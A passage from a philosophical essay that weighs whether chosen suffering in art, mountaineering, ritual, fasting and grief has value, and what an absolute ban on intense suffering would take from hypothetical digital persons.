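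Vincent van Gogh is the usual example of a link between suffering and art, which Singley, Goldwyn and colleagues tried to measure in *From Pen to Palette* (2026). They scored his letters for language suggesting a desire for death and measured how dense and irregular the brushwork was in his paintings. The two were weakly correlated (r = 0.193), with one accounting for less than 4% of the variation in the other. His brushwork also became slightly less complex over his last decade, when he painted almost everything he is famous for, so complexity isn't the same as quality.

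Other famous artists stopped working when they were unhappy. BBC Music Magazine's *Is there a link between mental illness and creativity?* links Sibelius's depression to his lack of output in his last three decades. People rarely cite him as a tortured genius, perhaps because he left no symphonies from those years that they could attribute to his suffering.

Experiments don't rely on famous artists, but they involve much less suffering. *The Role of Engagement, Honing, and Mindfulness in Creativity* (2018) describes one in which people wrote more creative stories in response to mildly threatening material than to unthreatening material, a benefit a writer could also get from reading a news report.

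### What treatment did to Edvard Munch's work

Patients with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia often stop taking their medication because they feel less creative on it, according to the 2011 Swedish study. The Norwegian painter Edvard Munch seems to have feared a similar loss. Overland's *‘I want to keep these sufferings’* takes its title from a remark usually attributed to him.

In 1908, after years of heavy drinking, Munch began to hallucinate and to believe that people were persecuting him. He entered Daniel Jacobson's clinic in Copenhagen and stayed for about eight months. He kept working there and painted a large portrait of Jacobson. Back in Norway he used brighter colours, painted an enormous sunrise for the university's assembly hall in Oslo, and continued to paint until he died in 1944, aged 80.

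Edvard Munch entered the clinic 15 years after he painted *The Scream* in 1893. Many critics think that his best pictures date from the 1890s, which could support his fear of getting well, but if his work declined after that decade, much of the decline happened while he was still drinking and unwell. Treatment also did not limit him to cheerful subjects, since he looks old and lonely in his late self-portraits. Nobody can know what he would have painted without treatment, or whether he would have lived long enough to paint it.

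Other artists report mixed effects. *Self-perceived relations between artistic creativity and mental illness* is based on interviews with 24 artists who had experienced mental illness. They said that symptoms could speed up or block their work, and that making art could affirm their identity or worsen their suffering. Simon Kyaga, who led the Swedish studies, told Karolinska Institutet (2012) that doctor and patient should agree on what to treat "and at what cost". An absolute ban would leave a digital artist no such choice about intense suffering, even if she was right about its effect on her work.

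### Work that comes easily

Mozart wrote his *Linz* Symphony in about four days, whereas Beethoven worked on his Fifth Symphony on and off for about four years. Few listeners think less of the *Linz* because Mozart wrote it quickly. If every symphony were as easy to write, audiences would lose nothing as long as the music was just as good.

Composers might lose something under a ban on suffering, because by Bradford's measure a work that takes little effort is a smaller achievement. People who write without ChatGPT also find their prose more meaningful than people who use it do. But Beethoven could have had the four years of effort without his deafness or his despair about it. He would still have needed some way of telling that a passage was not yet right.

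Dissatisfaction is usually what drives artists to revise. *Validation of the Chinese version of Emotion Regulation Strategies* describes making art as a process that begins with struggle and moves towards resolution and absorption in the work. A novelist delighted with her first draft might never write the better third draft. Maya could still revise a chapter if a strong one made her happier than a weak one, though she might not bother, just as she might leave the boiler broken. Her designers would have to make her care about the difference, but would not need to make her miserable, since most writers revise out of irritation rather than agony.

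Some art needs the artist's pain. The performer Bob Flanagan, the subject of a 1997 documentary, hammered nails through his own flesh. If he had felt nothing, the performance would have been a trick. If the pain was intense, a ban would end this kind of art, and skill could not replace the pain. A painting or a symphony doesn't need its maker's pain, because someone who learns that the maker was happy can still value what she sees or hears.

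### Why people seek out art that hurts

In an episode of Ingmar Bergman's television series *Scenes from a Marriage*, a woman called Marianne is delighted when her husband comes home early. He then tells her that he is leaving her that night for someone else. Smuts, in *Painful Art and the Limits of Well-Being*, calls the episode "emotionally devastating" and strongly recommends it. He uses such cases to set out the paradox of painful art, a conflict between four claims:

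- People seek only pleasant experiences and avoid painful ones.
- Some art gives audiences an experience that is painful overall.
- The audiences expect this.
- They choose to see it anyway.

Most philosophers who discuss the paradox reject the second claim. Some say other pleasures outweigh the pain, such as enjoying good acting or finding that we sympathise with others. David Hume is often read as saying that a writer's artistry converts the pain into pleasure. Others think art hurts less than it seems to because we can stop watching, or that we enjoy discovering how much we can bear.

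Smuts rejects the first claim instead. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't seeking pleasure, so people can also want to watch a film for other reasons. He thinks they want rich experiences, meaning ones that engage their thoughts, senses and emotions together. Intensity alone isn't enough, which is why he avoids films that show eye surgery.

He also thinks that the pain can be part of something valuable, as a brushstroke is part of a painting. After a loss, people often play sad songs that make them feel worse. Smuts suggests that they want to grasp the loss, and like Moller, he thinks that feeling it is part of grasping it.

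Smuts's evidence comes mainly from how people talk about art. They praise Bergman's series for devastating them and don't say it was worth watching despite the pain. But people also praise roller coasters for terrifying them, and most of them enjoy the ride. His examples of sad songs are better evidence, because a listener who feels worse after three minutes has had little plot or acting to make up for it. But she may like the melody more than she realises, and Smuts offers no measurements of how such listeners feel.

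An abolitionist would prefer the view that other pleasures outweigh the pain, because engineers could then keep the pleasures and remove the pain. Hume's view suits the abolitionist less, because an artist who converts sadness into pleasure needs some sadness to start with. If Smuts is right, a version of the episode that caused no pain would lack part of what viewers came for. But viewers can turn it off, it is over within an hour, and they know that Marianne is an actress, whereas a digital character might really suffer. Few viewers suffer so badly that a ban on intense suffering would apply to them.

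Smuts accepts that painful art may be bad for us. He thinks a person's well-being depends only on her experiences, but how worthwhile her life is also depends on things such as knowledge, love and achievement. In the *Iliad*, Achilles chooses a short life with lasting fame over a long and happy one, and Smuts thinks Achilles may have made his life more worth living while lowering his well-being. On this view, even if an abolitionist proved that a sad film lowers a viewer's well-being, that would not show she made a mistake in watching it.

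### Portraying suffering without having felt it

Artists often work from remembered suffering. *Dark Side of Creativity* (2013) describes a student who believed her poem drew on a powerful memory of pain and loss. Munch was 13 when his sister Sophie died of tuberculosis. He painted *The Sick Child* about eight years later and made new versions of it for four decades. If memory is enough, people who had suffered before a ban could go on making such art for the rest of their lives.

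Artists born after a ban on suffering would have to rely on other people's accounts of it. Stephen Crane was born six years after the American Civil War ended and had never seen a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage* (1895). He relied on what veterans had said and written, and some readers assumed that he had fought. But Crane had felt fear and shame in ordinary life and could draw on those feelings.

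Hume thought that a person who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade from those on either side of it. Crane may have done something similar with fear. Agony is harder to imagine this way because it is worse than anything a sheltered person has felt, so she has only milder feelings to work from. She would have to imagine her mildest sorrows getting steadily worse, and she might not realise that extreme pain can also drive out every other thought.

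After a ban on suffering, a novelist who had never suffered could still write about it convincingly by borrowing from diaries, medical records and *King Lear*. But she would find it hard to tell when she had made a mistake, because her readers would know no more about suffering than she did. They could compare her novel with the old diaries, and perhaps test whether they could tell real diaries from invented ones. These checks would show whether she could imitate an account of suffering, but not whether she or her readers understood it.

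Most people who read Primo Levi's account of Auschwitz have experienced nothing like it. They understand it less well than a survivor would, but few people would say that anyone should go through a camp to read him better. Under a ban on intense suffering, readers would lack comparable experience for many more books, but they could still draw on ordinary sadness and fear, which readers in the society that Pearce proposes could not.

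## Which part of a chosen ordeal carries its value

The table compares the five practices by what people choose, how bad it feels, and what would probably remain without the bad feeling.

| Practice | What people choose | How bad it feels | Would the good survive without the bad feeling? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountaineering | A hard and dangerous route | Weeks of cold, hunger and fear | Mostly, but not the proof that a climber can bear misery | Fair for puzzles and hobbies, weak for high mountains |
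| Painful rituals | Piercing or fire-walking, often to keep a vow | Often intense, for minutes or hours | Health and closeness probably would, but a vow to suffer might not | Weak, because devotees select themselves and no study removes only the pain |
| Fasting | Going without food that is available | Usually mild | Mostly, unless affliction has to hurt | Weak, because no study separates hunger from the rest of the fast |
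| Grief | Refusing relief after a death | Often intense, sometimes for months | Love probably would, but some mourners might not fully grasp the loss | Fair that love doesn't need lasting agony, very weak for the first weeks |
| Art | Keeping a painful condition for the sake of the work, or watching painful art | Anything from irritation to severe illness for artists, usually mild for audiences | Mostly, but not performances that consist of pain, or first-hand knowledge of agony | Mixed, and none of it concerns artists who have never suffered |

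In every row, most of the good would probably remain without the suffering. The clearest exceptions are climbers who want to prove that they can bear misery, devotees who have promised Murugan an ordeal, and performers who make art out of their own pain. These people mean to test themselves against suffering, offer it or show it. A good theory of ordeals should explain why suffering seems to matter so much to them when it seems to matter little in most cases.

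### Suffering as a means

The simplest theory is that suffering has only instrumental value. G. E. Moore gave a test for this in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If something is only a means to a good, the same good could exist without it under different laws of nature. For example, if human bodies released endorphins after a warm bath, a devotee could have the euphoria of the kavadi without the skewers. Most of the goods in the table seem to pass this test, which is the best argument for the instrumental view.

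Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, gives a more general reason to accept it. He argues that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it changes how her experiences feel. If fame could benefit someone who never felt its effects, he says, it could also benefit her after her death. But Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson became very famous after they died, and their lonely lives still seem unfortunate. Bramble concludes that only pleasures and pains make a life go well or badly for the person living it. If he is right, suffering can benefit a climber only by bringing her pleasure or sparing her worse pain. He admits the argument isn't decisive, because someone could say that fame improved van Gogh's life only slightly.

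The hardest case for the instrumental view is a climber who wants to have borne misery. Suppose she learned from a perfectly reliable brain scan that she would cope with a month of cold and fear. She would then know this without suffering, but might still want to go, because being able to do something is different from having done it. A defender of the instrumental view can say that she is wrong about what she would gain and that effort justification makes her later praise of the trip unreliable, but doubts about her testimony don't show that she is wrong.

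### Suffering as part of a better whole

Moore thought that some goods depend on their parts in a way that no change in the laws of nature could alter. His main example is the awareness of a beautiful object. He thought that awareness alone often has little value, and that a beautiful object nobody ever sees has little too, but that together they are worth a great deal. Removing a part of such a good leaves a different whole, even though the good can remain unchanged when a means to it is removed.

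He also distinguished two ways of valuing a whole. Its value "as a whole" is what the combination adds, and its value "on the whole" is that amount plus the values of its parts. A bad part stays just as bad inside a good whole, so the combination has to add enough to outweigh it.

The best argument for applying this idea to ordeals comes from courage. Nobody can bravely endure something she finds delightful, so courage requires something bad to endure. If courage is good for its own sake, part of its value depends on something bad, and no technology could change that.

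But Moore didn't think this justified real suffering. He argued that courage and compassion require only the thought of something bad, which can be imaginary, as when an audience pities King Lear. When the evil is real, he thought, it always outweighs the value that the response adds. A firefighter shows courage by rescuing a child, but that wouldn't justify starting the fire. An ideal world would therefore contain tragedies on stage and no actual suffering.

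Moore's view is a better defense of grief than of climbing. He thought that once an evil exists, it is better for someone to hate it, pity it or endure it than for nobody to respond. He also thought that adding a second evil could make things less bad overall, as when a wicked person is in pain, if the pain isn't too intense. A widow's sorrow might improve a bad situation because her husband is already dead, whereas a climber causes the misery that she then endures.

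Moore's principle leaves open how much value a combination adds. A defender of climbing can therefore accept the principle and reject his own weighing, for which Moore offers little argument, but someone could also use it to defend almost any suffering. The hardest case for the principle is an ordeal in which the climber has faced the danger, made the effort and finished the route, and a defender claims that her misery added something more. The defender has to explain what the misery added, because saying that the whole is better only repeats the claim.

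### Pain that seems good in itself

Some people seem to value the pain itself. Swenson, in *Pain's Evils*, imagines a weightlifter called Kylie who looks forward to the burning in her muscles. She and her training partner Kyle take a drug that removes the burn without affecting how much they can lift or how aware they are of their exertion. Kyle is delighted, but Kylie enjoys her workout less and won't use the drug again. Since the drug changes nothing else, it is hard to explain her choice by what the burn leads to.

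Kylie doesn't always like that sensation. On another day she slips, grabs a railing and tears a muscle. The pain feels exactly like the burn from lifting, but she curses it. When she carries a friend's couch up five flights of stairs, she hates the burn until it occurs to her on the third floor that this is a kind of weightlifting, and then she likes it. Swenson also describes Frances, an ascetic who welcomes whipping in religious ceremonies but begs for mercy when the state police whip her for information.

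Swenson concludes that a pain includes both a sensation and the person's reaction to it, which may contain dislike, fear, anger and helplessness. This explains how the same sensation can be welcome in the gym and awful on the way there. But it weakens the case for good suffering, because Kylie enjoys the burn in her muscles at the gym and so isn't having a markedly unpleasant experience. Swenson takes such cases to show that not everything that hurts is a pain. Banning intense suffering would not require stopping Kylie, however much her muscles hurt.

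A better example would be someone who hates an experience while having it and still finds it good for its own sake. Brady thinks grief can be like this when it fits the loss. The hard case for this view is an unchosen migraine that teaches nothing and isn't a response to anything. Few people would say it has any value. But if grief is good because it fits a death, or an ordeal is good because someone chose it, then the value seems to come from the fit or the choice, and none of it from the unpleasantness.

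Swenson argues that intense pain is also bad because it takes away the control over thoughts and movements that a person needs to be autonomous. He imagines a parent who must keep her hand in water as it comes to the boil, or her child will be killed. She feels her hand being pulled upwards and finds herself making excuses for giving in. If she fails, she may feel like a spectator as her hand leaves the water.

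A climber in enough distress may no longer be able to decide whether to turn back, which is awkward for people who defend ordeals on grounds of autonomy. But a parent who keeps her hand in the water has kept her self-control under great pressure, which is what many people admire in an ordeal. Swenson also thinks the two evils, aversion and lost control, can vary separately. In his example, a woman with a broken arm has 50 units of aversion and 50 of lost control. She could reasonably prefer a drug that cuts the lost control to 20 over one that cuts the aversion to 45. A climber might likewise want a drug that left her in pain but able to choose.

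### Endorsement and life stories

Frances's two whippings suggest that what matters is whether a person accepts her suffering. *But What Kind of Badness?* (Hookom 2011) discusses the view of the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Irwin Goldstein that pain is bad whatever anyone wants. Hookom finds it more plausible that pain is bad for us because we don't want it, a view he attributes to Kant. On a natural extension of this view, the value of an ordeal depends on whether the person endorses it on reflection. A person can endorse an ordeal without liking it, as Jasmin Paris did when she hated the end of the Barkley and still wanted to run it.

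The best argument for this view is that it distinguishes religious whipping from torture, and fasting from starvation, without implying that whipping or fasting feels good. Its hardest case is a woman who endorses her husband's blows because he has taught her that she deserves them. Her approval doesn't make the blows any better. A defender can require that endorsement be informed and free from manipulation. But a pointless headache is still pointless when the man who has it freely endorses it, so even this kind of endorsement may show only that letting someone suffer doesn't wrong them.

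J. David Velleman argued in "Well-Being and Time" (1991) that how well a life goes isn't simply the sum of how well its moments go. He compared two people who each have ten unhappy years of marriage and are happy afterwards. One gets divorced, finds happiness with somebody else and regards the ten years as wasted. The other stays, and the troubles lead to a better marriage. Even if both have had the same amounts of happiness and unhappiness, Velleman thought the second life goes better, because the bad years contributed to the good ones.

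This explains why a failed expedition can come to seem worthwhile after a later success, and why the same illness can be a turning point for one person and a waste for another. But a climber who dies in a storm has no later life in which to make use of her misery. And Velleman's example is about making the best of bad years, not seeking them out. Nobody should begin a miserable marriage because a happy ending would make a better story. The couple who stayed together also had to listen, apologise and change, and their story might have been just as good if that had been hard but not agonising.

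### What Nietzsche thought

In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche told people who wanted to end suffering that no hope was crazier, and said he would rather have suffering "higher and worse" than ever (translation quoted in Dunkle, *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, 2019). He also credited suffering with every improvement in humanity so far. Scholars disagree about what kind of value he thought suffering had.

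Derek Parfit, Brian Leiter and Brady read Nietzsche as saying that suffering is a means to greatness. Hassan (2016), in *Nietzsche on the Value of Suffering*, objects that a Christian could agree, since Christians can also regard suffering as regrettable but necessary for something better. Nietzsche, he points out, meant to overturn Christian values. Hassan adds that if only the result mattered, a great achievement would have been better without the struggle, and in his later work Nietzsche denied that it would have been.

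Bernard Reginster treats suffering as a component of greatness. On his reading, people want power, which means overcoming resistance to what they are trying to do. Nobody can overcome resistance unless there is some, and Reginster defines suffering as the experience of resistance, so anyone who wants greatness must want to suffer.

Hassan objects that a person can need something and still deplore it. Courage may require fear without making fear any less bad. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. An enabling condition stays bad but makes a greater good possible, while a contributor changes in value when it becomes part of the whole. Hassan argues that Nietzsche saw suffering as a contributor. For Nietzsche, a hero's struggle was beautiful, and the suffering was part of its beauty.

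In *Nietzsche's perspectives on suffering*, Janaway (2025) points out that resistance often isn't suffering. Someone absorbed in a difficult puzzle meets plenty of resistance but is probably enjoying herself. This is a serious problem for anyone who quotes Nietzsche against a ban on suffering, because Reginster's argument might defend only difficulty, not suffering.

Janaway himself thinks Nietzsche gave suffering no fixed value. Suffering always feels bad, but it doesn't follow that we always have a reason not to want it. Its value depends on who suffers, what else happens and how the person interprets it. Similarly, a vivid yellow brushstroke improves a van Gogh, would spoil Vermeer's *View of Delft*, and is neither good nor bad as a stray dab on a wall. Nietzsche didn't seek his terrible headaches, but he came to think that illness had made him a deeper thinker. If the same headaches had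 ended his career and left him in self-pity, they would simply have been bad.

This reading fits Nietzsche's remark that what nourishes a higher type of person may be almost poisonous to a lesser one. It also fits his sadness over Christians who tormented themselves with guilt. He thought their suffering had no real meaning.

### Romanticising other people's suffering

Praise for suffering can sound callous from someone who isn't in pain. Arthur Schopenhauer, whose pessimism Nietzsche was answering, told optimists to look at hospitals, prisons, torture chambers and slave quarters. As Janaway says, the hardships that mountaineers and philosophers embrace are a small minority of the world's suffering, and nobody campaigns to relieve hardships like Michelangelo's in painting the Sistine Chapel.

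To avoid this objection, Hassan limits Nietzsche's claim to the suffering that comes with striving for a goal, and to the few people capable of greatness. The limited claim doesn't imply that leukaemia or child abuse is beautiful. But it also offers little support for the value of an average climber's ordeal, or that of a poor man who carries a kavadi because his daughter is ill.

Janaway, by contrast, extends the claim to all kinds of suffering. He accepts that even paralysis or a sexual assault could turn out to be a good feature of someone's life if it was a necessary part of a sequence that led to psychological growth. He calls this view potentially troubling, and it is. A survivor may say this about her own life, but nobody could have known beforehand that she would grow, and most victims of terrible events would have preferred to grow some other way. Her growth may also have come more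 from what she did afterwards than from the assault. Even if Janaway is right about how suffering can look in hindsight, his view gives nobody a reason to inflict it or leave it unrelieved.

### One climb in made-up numbers

The theories differ on how much value a ban would destroy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a climb has 60 units of goods such as skill, effort and reaching the summit, and that its intense suffering would be worth −20 on its own. The substitute is the same climb on a perfect painkiller.

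| Theory | Climb with suffering | Painless climb | What a ban would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering is only a means, and the painkiller loses nothing | 60 − 20 = 40 | 60 | Gain 20 |
| Suffering improves the whole, but by less than it costs, as Moore thought | 60 − 20 + 15 = 55 | 60 | Gain 5 |
| Suffering improves the whole by more than it costs | 60 − 20 + 30 = 70 | 60 | Lose 10 |
| This suffering is good in itself | 60 + 20 = 80 | 60 | Lose 20 |
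| Endorsement cancels the badness, and she wants to reach the summit | 60 + 0 = 60 | 60 | Make no difference |
| Endorsement cancels the badness, and she wants to bear misery | 60 + 0 = 60 | 10 | Lose 50 |

In all six rows, the ban makes the climber worse off by W + D − S, where S is how bad the suffering is, W is the extra value of combining it with everything else, and D is the part of the other goods' value that would disappear without it. If suffering is good in itself, S is negative. In the last row, D is 50 because most of what she wanted was to find out whether she could bear the misery.

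Hassan would say that in a good whole such as the climb, the suffering itself becomes worth +10, instead of staying at −20 and producing a bonus of 30. The total is 70 either way, so the dispute about contributors and enabling conditions affects whether the climber should regret her suffering, but not what she would lose under a ban.

A ban on intense suffering would still allow milder suffering, so the painless climb isn't always the right comparison. Suppose suffering just below the threshold subtracts 8 units and still produces 25 of the 30 extra units. The milder climb is then worth 60 − 8 + 25 = 77, compared with 70 for the original climb. The ban would improve her climb even though suffering does add to its value. With these numbers, the ban would make her climb worse only if more than 12 of the 30 extra units depended on suffering above the threshold. Meaning levelled off in the Sudoku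 experiments, which gives a little reason to doubt that so many would.

Hassan also doubts that values always add up like money. Someone who admires the cleverness of a crime and feels equal contempt for its purpose isn't left indifferent. The doubt is fair, but anyone deciding on a ban still has to judge whether the loss matters more than the suffering.

### False memories of an ordeal

Nozick's experience machine suggests a way to test these theories. Suppose Nora climbs a mountain in misery and remembers it for the rest of her life. Ines has never left her home town, but a surgeon gives her a perfect copy of Nora's memories. Ines is as proud as Nora, tells the same stories and is as grateful for a warm bed.

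If an ordeal mattered only for what it left behind, Ines would be better off than Nora, since she has the same later pleasures and less pain. Bramble's view implies that she is better off, but most people would probably think that she had missed something, and she would be dismayed to learn the truth. Dunkle similarly argues that painting a beautiful picture improves a painter's life even if a fire destroys the picture at once.

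But Ines missed the climb as well as the suffering. To separate the two, suppose that Ruth climbed the same mountain on the painkiller, and that the surgeon then gave her a false memory of having been miserable. If she found out, she might be annoyed at the surgeon but otherwise relieved, because she had still climbed the mountain, found the route and reached the top. She would have lost something important only if she had gone to learn whether she could bear the misery.

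Tess, by contrast, lies on a table while a machine makes her cold, exhausted and terrified on an imaginary mountain. She suffers exactly as much as Nora and believes she is suffering to reach a summit. Hardly anyone would rather be Tess than Ruth, which suggests that suffering adds little value unless the climb is real, and that a real climb is still valuable without suffering.

These reactions are only moderately good evidence. People may recoil from a surgeon who tampers with memories, whatever the memories are about. The life-story view can also explain why Ruth's false memory bothers us, since she misunderstands how she got where she is. That would be a reason to tell her the truth, but it wouldn't be a reason to make her suffer.

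### Would anyone add suffering?

People may defend the suffering in climbing or grief only because they are used to it. We can test this by asking whether they would add suffering to a good practice that doesn't have it. Dunkle considers a scholar who injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, under her skin before writing an essay. The essay would be harder to write, but it seems absurd that the injection would make it a better achievement.

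Hassan is more willing to accept such a conclusion. He imagines Beethoven composing only in the dark, on the worst instruments he can find, and putting his hand in a flame every few minutes. If Beethoven still wrote equally good music, Hassan says, he would have achieved more. Hassan does not recommend this, because even Beethoven would soon have been unable to compose. But even if the flame had no effect on the music, a friend would tell him to stop, and would hardly feel that she was depriving him of anything.

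People add difficulty to their activities much more readily than they add pain. Bradford thinks that we would invent challenges for ourselves even in a utopia where anything we need is available at the touch of a button. Dunkle doubts that an artist would clearly do better to take an easier project with the same pay, praise and artistic merit. He also notes that the strain of hard creative work feels very different from a headache. Climbers choose steeper routes and crossword solvers choose harder puzzles, but crossword solvers don't add physical discomfort to the task.

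A defender can reply that suffering belongs in some practices and not in others, just as the yellow brushstroke belongs in the van Gogh and not in the Vermeer. That may be so, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if climbing a mountain involved just the right amount of suffering. Anyone who believes it does should be able to say whether a particular climb would be better with a slightly worse headache.

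Some people deliberately add suffering to an ordeal. A few kavadi bearers walk to the temple in shoes made of upright nails, though they could go barefoot. They do this because they want to offer their pain to Murugan as well as reach the temple, and more pain makes a larger offering.

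## What digital persons would lose under a ban without exceptions

A digital devotee might also want to offer pain to Murugan, and an absolute ban would stop him even if he knew exactly what he was asking for. People who propose limits on digital suffering have mostly been thinking about a different problem, how people treat the minds they make, own and put to work.

### Proposals to limit digital suffering

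In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He argued that evolution has already caused one explosion of suffering on Earth, and that nobody should risk another before scientists understand what consciousness and suffering are. His moratorium would keep digital persons from existing, so none would be deprived of chosen hardships such as climbing.

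*We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports a delay of this kind or, if that proves impossible, at least a ban on artificial suffering. Its author finds it hard to imagine anyone arguing strongly for a right to create such suffering. A digital Jasmin Paris might argue for that right, at least when the suffering is her own.

Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2023) offer tentative principles in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. They advise against making minds that would probably live in misery, even if those minds would consent, because their makers could have engineered that consent. They also oppose creating suffering minds for entertainment, though a contented digital actor could play King Lear. They allow that some limited harms might be justified where people could permissibly treat a human the same way. They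 expect fewer such cases for digital minds, since it may be easier to build ones that reach important goals without suffering.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, contains a much narrower rule. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the rule prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards the company's models. It covers only extreme cases with no discernible purpose, and users may still get frustrated or write dark fiction. It restricts what users do to a model and doesn't address what a model might choose for itself. Nobody knows whether any current AI system can suffer, so the digital climbers and mourners below are hypothetical.

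### A person who chooses only for herself

The discussion from here on concerns a digital person who is competent, knows roughly what her ordeal will be like and chooses it for herself alone. Nobody designed her to want it or pays her for it, and she can stop at any moment.

Choosing for oneself alone is harder for a digital person than for a human, because a digital person can be copied. Bostrom and Shulman worry that someone unusually compliant could copy herself until her copies formed an enormous exploited underclass. If Paris agreed to one agonising hour and then started 1,000 copies of herself at the beginning of it, the copies would go through 1,000 agonising hours between them, and any of them might want to stop. In this example, therefore, Paris also makes no copies, and nobody stores the hour to run it again.

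These assumptions exclude the abuses that make a ban most attractive. Anyone who still supports an absolute ban must think either that this person would be better off without her ordeal or that her loss is acceptable because the ban protects others.

Metzinger's argument gives little reason to overrule her. He defines negative experience as experience that a conscious system would rather not go through if it had a choice, and she chooses to continue. He also distinguishes risks people take voluntarily from risks they impose on minds that might not accept them. But his definition could wrongly exclude her ordeal from negative experience, because she may hate every minute of it and continue only for the sake of something else.

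A ban that applied only to digital minds would also need a reason for treating them differently. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. A digital Paris can fairly ask why she may not run the Barkley if a biological Paris may. Bostrom and Shulman accept that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, and the ease of copying a digital mind might be a good enough reason to treat the two differently.

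### A climber, a pilgrim, a faster, a mourner and a composer

The climber has a backup, so in a fatal fall she would lose only what has happened since she last saved it. If Ebert and Robertson are right that danger is part of the value of mountaineering, she lost that part when she became digital, whether or not suffering is banned. She could regain it by deleting the backup, which a ban on intense suffering would not forbid. Her mountain may also be a simulation, though she could borrow a robot body and climb a real one.

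Under the ban, a digital climber would keep the route, the skill, the chance of failing and a good deal of cold and tiredness, but she would lose the chance to find out whether she can bear misery. That test might show more about her than about a human climber, who can't stop being cold in a storm just by deciding to. The digital climber could end her misery with a single command, so every minute she continued would be her choice.

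Under the ban, the digital pilgrim still has the prayers, the procession, the heavy altar and his family's dinner. He has no flesh to pierce, and any wound he simulates can heal at once. His pain is also a poor signal of commitment, because he could secretly turn it off. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector that could search private hardware for crimes, report the result and then discard its memories of the search. A similar inspector could tell the other devotees whether he was sincere, so nobody would need to suffer to prove it. But if he promised Murugan intense pain before he became digital, the ban would make him break that promise.

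The person who fasts loses the least, because a day's hunger is usually mild. Becoming digital has already changed her fast much more than the ban would, since she runs on electricity and feels hungry only if her designers made her able to. She can still turn down a simulated lunch she would have enjoyed, but she gives up no nourishment and has less in common with people who go hungry because they are poor. A digital hunger striker could pressure a government by refusing electricity, and the ban would not stop her as long as shutting down didn't hurt.

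The mourner may have less to mourn, because her husband could have a backup too. If he returns with the last month missing, she has lost a shared holiday and some conversations, but not him. If he was human, or had refused to keep a backup, his death is final. Under the ban she could still mourn him, but without the worst of the early agony. If she believes that this agony is how she takes in his death, being spared it may be the most serious loss in all five cases.

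Her grief might also be badly timed for the other people in her life. Bostrom and Shulman think the amount of experience a mind has depends on how fast it runs. If she ran 1,000 times faster than a human, she would live through a year of grief in under nine hours of human time, and her human friends might offer their condolences after it had faded. Slowing down would solve this problem, which the ban would not affect.

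The composer needs to be dissatisfied with a weak passage, which hardly requires intense suffering. If she went deaf, she could repair her hearing, so she would never have to compose deaf, as Beethoven did. The ban matters more to a performer like Bob Flanagan, whose art consisted of real pain. It could also restrict a digital novelist. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a powerful mind might imagine a character in enough detail to make the character conscious and able to suffer. The novelist's consent would not cover the character's suffering, so a rule against causing it could be justified even if she were free to do anything to herself.

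### Where the law draws the line

These losses depend on how much suffering the law allows. Suppose 0 is a neutral feeling and −10 is agony that destroys the mind. In an invented example, the worst moment is −2 for the composer, −3 for the faster, −6 for the climber, −7 for the pilgrim and −8 for the mourner.

| Worst feeling the law allows | Whose practice would have to change |
|---|---|
| 0 | All five |
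| −3 | The climber's, the pilgrim's and the mourner's |
| −6 | The pilgrim's and the mourner's |
| −9 | Nobody's |

People who call for limits disagree about where to draw this line. The forum post at one point describes a ban on beings whose experience is "dominated by suffering", which would allow the mourner's worst week if the rest of her life was good. Later its author proposes that digital minds spend no time below zero. The composer could then never feel irritated by a bad bar, though she might still enjoy a good bar more than a bad one. Bostrom and Shulman want digital minds to spend an overwhelming share of their time above zero and none far below it, which would allow hunger and possibly a cold night on a ridge.

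In his essay *Serious Stories* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, considers a much narrower restriction. He would remove pain that wears a mind down until it breaks, but keep the pain of a burned finger or the end of a love affair. He wants a world with "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people". All five digital persons could probably continue much as before in such a world.

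Yudkowsky also suggests making minds harder to damage. A climber could then face a worse storm without breaking, but the proposal also reveals a weakness in drawing the line at broken people, as he does. A law that protected people only from breaking would leave a victim tough enough to stay sane under torture in agony. The law would have to limit how bad an experience feels as well as the damage it does.

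Nobody yet knows how to measure the intensity of suffering in a digital mind. Metzinger proposes starting by counting the smallest units of suffering, single moments in which a mind feels something bad as its own, though he accepts that intensity matters too. If only the count mattered, a long fast with mild hunger could rank as worse than a few seconds of the worst pain, so a count alone would be a poor basis for a ban on intense suffering.

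### Minds that were never able to suffer

An upload, a digital copy of a human brain, might remember walking beside her father while he carried his kavadi. She might have planned for years to carry one herself, and her friends might expect her to. A permanent ban would frustrate that plan and separate her from people she loves. A new mind whose designers left out the capacity to suffer would have no such plan, and the ban would not stop it from doing anything it wanted to do.

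Metzinger suggests how designers might make such a mind. He thinks a being can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, has states that feel bad, and can't step back from those states. Designers could therefore prevent suffering by leaving out bad feelings, as Pearce would with his gradients of well-being. They could also build a mind that saw its frustrated wishes as mere representations and so never identified with them. A climber of the second kind would register that her body was cold without feeling that the coldness was happening to her. She could still reach the summit, but she would not have endured anything.

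It is hard to say that such a mind has lost anything. People don't regret being unable to echolocate like bats. If the new mind has friends, difficult work and things it cares about, its life could be as good as the upload's. It might read *King Lear* and become curious about agony, but that curiosity wouldn't show that its life is defective without agony.

Bostrom and Shulman distrust a mind's consent to misery if its makers engineered that consent, but a mind's contentment with a painless life could be engineered too, so neither attitude is good evidence about which life is better. Wrongly accepting misery is the much worse mistake, because the mind suffers terribly, whereas a mind that wrongly accepts a painless life misses a good that it doesn't want. That seems a sufficient reason to make new minds without the capacity for intense suffering, at least at first, but it isn't a reason to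 take the capacity away from an upload who wants to keep it.

### Being changed by someone else

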